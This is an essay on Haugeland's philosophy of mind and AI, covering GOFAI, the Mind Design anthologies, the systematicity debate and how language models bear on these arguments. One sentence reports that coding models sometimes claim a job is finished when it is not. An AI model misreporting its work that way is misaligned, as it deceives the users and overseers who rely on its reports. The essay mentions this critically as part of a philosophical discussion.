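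In *True Believers*, which Haugeland included in *Mind Design II*, Dennett (1981) offers an alternative. We can predict what a pot will do on a hot burner from its physical makeup. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring from what it was designed to do, without knowing whether it has springs or a battery. With a chess computer, it often works better to take what he calls the *intentional stance*. You treat the computer as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. For example, you predict that it won't take your knight because it "knows" that it would then lose a rook. Dennett's thesis is that anything whose behavior this method predicts reliably and extensively is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

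This is close to Haugeland's 1981 reply about the robot's opinions, since both treat behavior as decisive. One worry is that the method applies too widely. Dennett uses it on thermostats, clams and even lightning, which an electrician told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". Much therefore depends on the requirement that the method yield many predictions, since treating lightning as an agent yields only one or two useful ones, compared with thousands for a person.

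By 2006 Haugeland required more than predictable behavior. He told Pagondiotis that asking how anything can be about anything is ultimately the same as asking how there can be a difference between being right and being wrong that depends on the things themselves. The vending machine has no such difference of its own, because the bottler decides what counts as a mistake and the machine has nothing at stake.

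Haugeland's example of something that meets the standard is science. Scientists have careful experimental practices and theories that rule out some of the results those practices could produce. Their theories can therefore clash with their findings, a risk astrologers don't run. Because a clash has no effect on someone who doesn't mind it, scientists also have to care whether theory and observation agree, which Haugeland calls ordinary responsibility. When no amount of work removes the conflict, they have to face the possibility of giving up the whole theory. Haugeland connects this deeper responsibility with what the philosopher Martin Heidegger called authenticity. He thinks that "at least sometimes and in some people" this responsibility is necessary for the original intentionality that distinguishes human beings.

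Haugeland was "quite confident" that computational machines were incapable of responsibility. He argued that a person can refuse to follow a rule, while a computer can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. He rejected as "absurd, and even vile" the idea that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is simply obeying a higher-priority rule of their own.

This is a change from 1981, when he challenged skeptics to name a test that a perfectly behaved robot would fail. In 2006 he named an ingredient himself and said that machines can't have it. His reason concerns how computers work and would apply however well one behaved, so he seems to have meant more than that no computer will ever *act* responsibly. That weaker claim would have kept him within the poor substitute argument.

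It is also a weak reason by his own standards. Hardware has to follow its program, but neurons have to follow the laws of physics too, and Haugeland had insisted in 1981 that a description of a machine at one level may not fit it at another. A system several levels above the hardware might consider an instruction and reject it. His account of responsibility is much better than his argument that computers can't have it.

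### The doubts in 2026

Today's language models have no trouble with the box in the pen, and they can take the microfilm into account, without searching a store of facts. A model converts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers. Each of its many layers adjusts a token's numbers based on the surrounding tokens and what the model learned in training. "Box" and "in" shift the numbers for "pen" toward the meaning "enclosure", and "microfilm" can shift them back toward "writing instrument". Each layer compares tokens in pairs, and larger combinations build up from layer to layer, so the program never has to list all the combinations that might matter.

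The same models can explain why the rat story is funny and choose a German word that conveys embarrassment. Either they have a sense of self or choosing the right word doesn't require one, and the second explanation seems simpler. People who get embarrassed have written a great deal about it, and a network can learn from their writing which words fit which situations. Haugeland was wrong that translating the story takes a sense of self, though he may still have been right that being embarrassed does.

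He had also left open whether "art, invention, and discovery" were within a semantic engine's reach. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to a program, scores the results with automatic tests, and carries the best versions into the next round. AI systems have since solved much harder mathematical problems. These are discoveries by any ordinary standard, but they come from a field where a computer can check the answer, and Haugeland expected computers to excel there. Language models' success in ordinary conversation is stronger evidence against him, because conversation has no such check.

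The poor substitute argument has therefore done badly as a prediction about computers but well as a prediction about GOFAI, because the machines that managed ordinary language don't work the way GOFAI researchers said they would. Programmers didn't write down what people know about pens and then devise rules for finding the relevant part. Some models do write out their reasoning in words before answering, which looks a little like the old symbol manipulation, but a trained network determines each step.

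A language model seems to fit Haugeland's broad definition of a semantic engine, which is an automatic formal system whose outputs consistently make sense under some interpretation. The position is the text so far, a move adds one token, and the machine makes each move by itself. Models often pick tokens partly at random, but Haugeland remarks in a note that randomizers don't affect his point. Read as ordinary English, the outputs mostly make sense. GOFAI also held that the sense comes from manipulating internal symbols, whereas a language model is a large connectionist network that gets from one token to the next by arithmetic on learned numbers. The 1981 idea that a semantic engine could act intelligently has held up rather well, but the definition is so broad that it covers almost any digital machine that produces sensible language, whether or not it works as people do.

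Haugeland's point about skill is harder to assess. He said that neither language nor skilled action could be what it is without the other, yet language models became fluent mainly by processing text, without practicing any physical skill. His defenders can reply that people with bodies wrote the text. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a related complaint that people know what a tickle is because they have felt one, while a model can only connect the word to other words. This complaint is a hollow shell argument, since it no longer predicts that the machine will perform badly. As machines have improved, much of the skepticism about them has shifted toward arguments of this kind.

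In a 2022 survey cited by Mitchell and Krakauer, 51 percent of 480 specialists in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer also explain why a high test score may not show understanding. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test that asked which of two statements fit an argument, but words such as "not" had helped give away the answer. When researchers altered the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than chance. We can't draw conclusions about current models from that result, but it is the sort of evidence Haugeland asked for in 1981, when he urged people to look for patterns in the failures.

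Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made Haugeland's remark that computers don't give a damn central to *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Smith distinguishes *reckoning*, the calculation computers excel at, from *judgment*, which requires commitment to the world that one's thoughts are about. To judge, a system would have to care about the difference between its picture of the world and the world itself. Smith grants that learned networks handle messy detail better than GOFAI did, but he thinks they still only reckon.

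Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply a similar standard to language models in *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024). They argue that the models' output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech that is indifferent to the truth, because the models produce plausible text whether or not it is true. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite side in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions, then argue that answering a question requires knowledge and that knowledge requires belief. By similar steps, they conclude that ChatGPT has a full set of mental states, including desires and intentions.

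Cappelen and Dever's argument is much like Haugeland's in 1981, but it has a weakness that his argument about an imaginary robot didn't have. Language models learned from human writing, so a model may produce the words "I'm hurt" only because people do. How a model responds when it gets something wrong is better evidence. Models that write software run their programs and revise them when they fail, which is at least the outward form of what Haugeland called ordinary responsibility. But they also sometimes report that a job is finished when it isn't, and if a person did that often, we would wonder whether they cared about getting it right.

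## How did the anthologies and the word GOFAI shape teaching and later debate?

The three editions of *Mind Design* (1981, 1997 and 2023) are a rough record of what philosophers thought students of AI should read. The thirteen chapters of the 1981 edition include nothing on neural networks, whereas seven of the sixteen in the 1997 edition are about them. The 2023 edition, which the library catalog credits to Haugeland, Craver and Klein, has twenty-four chapters, only seven of them from the 1997 edition.

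| Edition | Chapters kept from the previous edition | New chapters |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | | Haugeland (two), Newell and Simon, Pylyshyn, Minsky, Marr, McDermott, Dreyfus, Putnam, Dennett, Searle, Fodor, Davidson |
| 1997 | Newell and Simon, Minsky, Dreyfus, Searle | Haugeland, Turing, Dennett, Rumelhart, Smolensky, Paul Churchland, Rosenberg, Fodor and Pylyshyn, Ramsey with Stich and Garon, Clark, Brooks, van Gelder |
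| 2023 | Haugeland, Turing, Newell and Simon, Dennett, Searle, Rumelhart, Brooks | Craver and Klein, Marr, Maley, Levesque, Russell, Fodor, Mitchell, Boden, Egan, Buckner, Haas, Clark, Pearl, Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski, Cowie and Woodward, Haugeland, Webb |

Only two papers appear in all three anthologies: Newell and Simon's statement of the physical symbol system hypothesis, and Searle's Chinese room. Akman thought Haugeland could easily have left out Newell and Simon's paper in 1997, because every modern AI textbook already covered the same material, but Craver and Klein kept it. Searle's inclusion is easier to explain, because he argues that even a perfect program would understand nothing, so better programs can't make his paper out of date.

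The 2023 edition of Mind Design dropped the chapters by Marvin Minsky and Hubert Dreyfus. Minsky had proposed that a machine store its knowledge in "frames", which are outlines of familiar situations with slots for the details. Dreyfus had criticized frames along with several other symbolic projects of the 1970s. Students who will never encounter frames have little reason to read a criticism of them.

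The 1997 additions also went well beyond neural networks. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots with no central model of the world. One layer of control kept the robot from bumping into things, a second made it wander, and a third sent it toward distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors fairly directly. Brooks said he worked from engineering considerations alone, and he invited philosophers to use his robots as an example "on any side of any fence".

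Timothy van Gelder proposed that the mind is not a computer. His model was James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. A computer would do this by measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed, calculating a correction and adjusting the steam valve. In Watt's device, the engine spins a pair of weighted arms, which swing outward as it speeds up and close the valve. The speed and the angle of the arms affect each other continuously, without symbols or separate steps. Van Gelder thought the governor was a better archetype for theories of cognition than the Turing machine. Akman called this "chilling" and hoped the research program would prove barren.

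Craver and Klein arranged *Mind Design III* by subject, with parts on computation, intelligence, understanding, modeling the world, neuroscience, and the body. They dropped van Gelder's contribution and almost all of the 1997 edition's debate over connectionism. By then nobody had to argue that neural networks were worth taking seriously. The new edition came out just as the technology was changing again. Although the publisher's description mentions ChatGPT answering questions in iambic pentameter, none of the chapter titles refer to language models.

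### Could a network explain why thoughts come in families?

The debate that Craver and Klein dropped concerns whether a network could be a theory of thinking at all. In a 1988 paper that Haugeland reprinted in shortened form, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that connectionists couldn't explain a feature of thought they called *systematicity*. For example, anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John".

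A symbolic system represents "John saw Mary" by something like SAW(John, Mary), an expression with separate parts for John, Mary and seeing. A system that can build this expression has all the parts it needs to build SAW(Mary, John). It can also infer that someone saw Mary by replacing one part. A network might instead have one pattern of activity for each sentence, and nothing about networks in general requires the two patterns to share any parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn advised connectionists to give up on theories of thought and study how the brain implements a symbol system.

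Paul Smolensky, who also has a chapter in the 1997 volume, worked out a reply in the late 1980s. He represented both the things in a sentence and the roles they play as lists of numbers, and combined them using an operation called a *tensor product*. In a simplified example that leaves out the verb, John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the role of the one who sees is (0.6, 0.8), and the role of the one seen is (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying each of John's numbers by each of the first role's numbers puts John in that role and gives a grid with the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6). Putting Mary in the other role gives the rows (2.4, −1.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Adding the two grids gives the rows (3, −1) and (2, 1), which represent John seeing Mary.

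No number in this grid belongs to John or Mary alone, but a network can still get John back. It multiplies each row by the role of the one who sees and adds up the results:

- 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1
- 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

This works because the two roles, drawn as arrows, are at right angles and have length one. If John and Mary swap roles, the grid's rows become (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4). A network of this kind that can represent John seeing Mary can also represent Mary seeing John, because it can put anyone in any role.

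However, Smolensky had to design the network to do this. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that he agreed systematicity follows almost automatically from symbols but takes considerable ingenuity to get from a network. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that he had found a clever way to implement their theory.

The 1997 volume also contains a more radical response to networks. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argue that if certain connectionist models are right about the mind, beliefs don't exist, but they take no position on whether the models are right. In the next chapter, Andy Clark argues against both them and Fodor and Pylyshyn, because he thinks whether a symbol is present always depends on what is processing it. The grid above is a fair illustration, since John is present for any process that can multiply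 by the right role, while for any other process there are only four numbers.

Clark's point seems right, and it fits Haugeland's own view that one physical object can be several machines at once. It means we can't decide whether a network has symbols just by looking for separate pieces inside it. But it doesn't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why everybody who can think the one thought can think the other.

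### The dispute in 2026

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni said in *Nature* that they had met the challenge. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on many tiny invented languages. Each language has four words for colored discs and three words for operations on them. Suppose "dax" means a red disc and "dax blicket" means three red discs. A learner who then hears that "kiki" means a green disc should be able to work out that "kiki blicket" means three green discs. Lake and Baroni also gave the task to people, who, unlike the network, had not practiced on similar languages.

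Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had called perfectly systematic. They kept the example phrases, generated 100 new test phrases, and tried each with every assignment of words to colors. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes wrong on 24, and always wrong on 25.

They looked closely at one phrase. The operation "surround" puts one color on both sides of another, "after" reverses the order of two sequences, and "thrice" repeats a color three times. If blue is the color that the examples show only by itself, "red surround blue after blue thrice" should give three blue discs followed by red, blue, red. The network got this right in 1,993 of 4,320 versions, or 46 percent. Shuffling the order of the examples raised the figure to 64 percent. Some of the wrong answers fit another way of grouping the words, but counting those as correct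 still gives only 70 percent without shuffling and 86 percent with it. Accuracy also depended on which color the examples showed only by itself. Without shuffling, it was 62 percent for green and 16 percent for yellow.

The network had been trained on operations that produced between two and eight discs. It couldn't learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once, which only requires leaving it as it is. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without operations of length four, it couldn't reliably learn them.

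These are serious failures for a network that was supposed to settle the matter. They are weaker evidence about networks in general, since this one had learned only these small languages. Lake and Baroni reported that GPT-4 scored 58 percent on their task, but GPT-4 is several generations old. Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't test their new phrases on people, though they strongly suspect that people would do better. They are probably right, at least about repeating something nine times.

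Their other argument would hold even if the network had made no mistakes. Suppose a language has exactly four sentences: "a sees a", "a sees b", "b sees a" and "b sees b". A mind could store all four in a list and behave perfectly. But the list doesn't explain why every mind that speaks the language has all four, since a list of three would be just as easy to store. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a theory on which a mind with only three of the sentences would be peculiar.

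It is less clear that symbolic theories meet this standard themselves. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede in a footnote that someone could write a symbolic grammar in which only certain names may come first, so that it could represent Ann introducing Bill but not Bill introducing Ann. They answer that this grammar would be more complicated than the ordinary one and would need special justification. Connectionists could try a similar defense. A network with limited capacity that learns from a great many sentences might need less of that capacity to reuse what it has learned about "Ann" than to store every sentence about Ann separately. This would explain systematicity by how minds learn, rather than by their structure, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did. Lake and Baroni didn't show that their training guarantees this, so the challenge still stands, but it looks more like unfinished work than a reason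 to abandon networks.

### In the classroom

Akman, who recommended the 1997 edition for graduate courses, complained that it emphasized connectionism heavily and that some readers might think this unwarranted. He also missed the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Donald Davidson, whom Haugeland had dropped, and he wanted an index. The emphasis on connectionism looks much better now than it did in 1998. A student who worked through those seven chapters was better prepared for the next quarter century of AI than one who read only about symbols.

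Some teachers preferred the 1981 anthology. A computer science course page from the University at Buffalo, apparently for fall 2001, includes its introduction, "Semantic Engines", among the readings. Haugeland had replaced that introduction with "What Is Mind Design?" four years earlier, so the instructor must have gone back to the 1981 volume. The Open University's course text and the lecture notes from Corpus Christi draw on the 1985 monograph instead. We can't tell from a few course pages how many students read any of these books, but teachers used them for quite different purposes, from explaining what a computer is to telling the history of modern philosophy.

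Craver and Klein planned *Mind Design III* for teaching. Each part has a new introduction, with suggestions for coursework and further reading. The journal *Teaching Philosophy* reviewed the book in 2024.

The word GOFAI also reached students, but sometimes with a different meaning. Swarthmore College's course page *GOFAI* equates it with "symbolicism" and describes a computer's symbols as collections of ones and zeros. Haugeland had warned against treating symbols this way, because the ones that matter may be several levels above the bits. If handling ones and zeros were enough, a neural network running on an ordinary computer would also be GOFAI, and the word would no longer distinguish one kind of AI from another.

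### What the label does to symbolic AI

Haugeland called the approach "old-fashioned" because it was already losing ground. In the interview with Pagondiotis, he recalls that it had dominated AI, cognitive psychology and even linguistics for about a quarter of a century, but by the mid-1980s many younger scientists were turning to connectionism. In the same interview he describes GOFAI as a "vibrant" research program and the first serious attempt to give machines the general, flexible intelligence of ordinary people, so he didn't mean the name as mere mockery. He later contributed a chapter called *Farewell to GOFAI?* to a collection.

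In 1997 Haugeland paired GOFAI with *new-fangled AI*, or NFAI, which covers all scientific mind design that isn't GOFAI. NFAI is a much weaker category, because GOFAI stands for two definite claims about how people think, while NFAI researchers share only their rejection of that combination. Connectionists, for example, generally think that networks represent the world in some way, whereas Brooks called his chapter "Intelligence without Representation". The term NFAI never caught on as GOFAI did.

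As the word GOFAI caught on, its meaning broadened. In the handbook chapter *GOFAI*, Boden (2014) uses it for classical symbolic AI in general, including programs built only because they are useful, which Haugeland had excluded. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, say that GOFAI corresponds to the simplest kind of logical agent, which acts on a set of logical rules, and that such rules can hardly capture every contingency. Other writers use the word for systems with hand-written symbols, although Haugeland's definition doesn't specify where the symbols come from. Some treat it as a synonym for "logical AI", although McCarthy criticized Haugeland's book for ignoring logic.

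Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, thought people should stop using the word GOFAI. His paper *GOFAI Considered Harmful (And Mythical)* (2015) calls Haugeland's account of GOFAI incoherent and GOFAI itself a myth. McDermott had criticized the old school too. His chapter in the 1981 anthology, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", made fun of researchers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the names. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, jokingly described him as a disillusioned "logicist", someone who had once hoped to build AI on formal logic.

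"Myth" is too strong. Newell and Simon held a view very close to the one Haugeland described. Their 1963 paper was titled "GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought", and their physical symbol system hypothesis made a similar claim about intelligence in general. But McDermott has a point if "GOFAI" is supposed to cover everyone who wrote symbolic programs. McCarthy didn't offer his programs as a theory of how people think, and Samuel's checkers program adjusted numerical weights, which isn't much like reasoning in symbols.

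Boden's own defense of symbolic AI is more measured. She says it is a mistake to use "AI" to mean only GOFAI, and she lists connectionism and robotics among the alternatives. But she also thinks critics underrate GOFAI. In her view, a 1988 collection favoring connectionism underestimates symbolic AI and overestimates connectionism. The later success of neural networks undermines the second charge, but her defense of symbolic AI holds up better. By her account, the 2010 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook still gave more weight to GOFAI than to connectionism, twenty-five years after Haugeland called symbolic AI old-fashioned.

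She also finds the main idea of Brooks's kind of robotics in Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), which she considers a classic account of GOFAI. Simon describes an ant whose path across a beach is complicated because the beach is, though the ant may be following quite simple rules. This idea falls outside Haugeland's definition, even though Simon fits that definition better than any other researcher.

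GOFAI is therefore a fair name for a hypothesis about the mind and a poor name for everything that symbolic programmers did.
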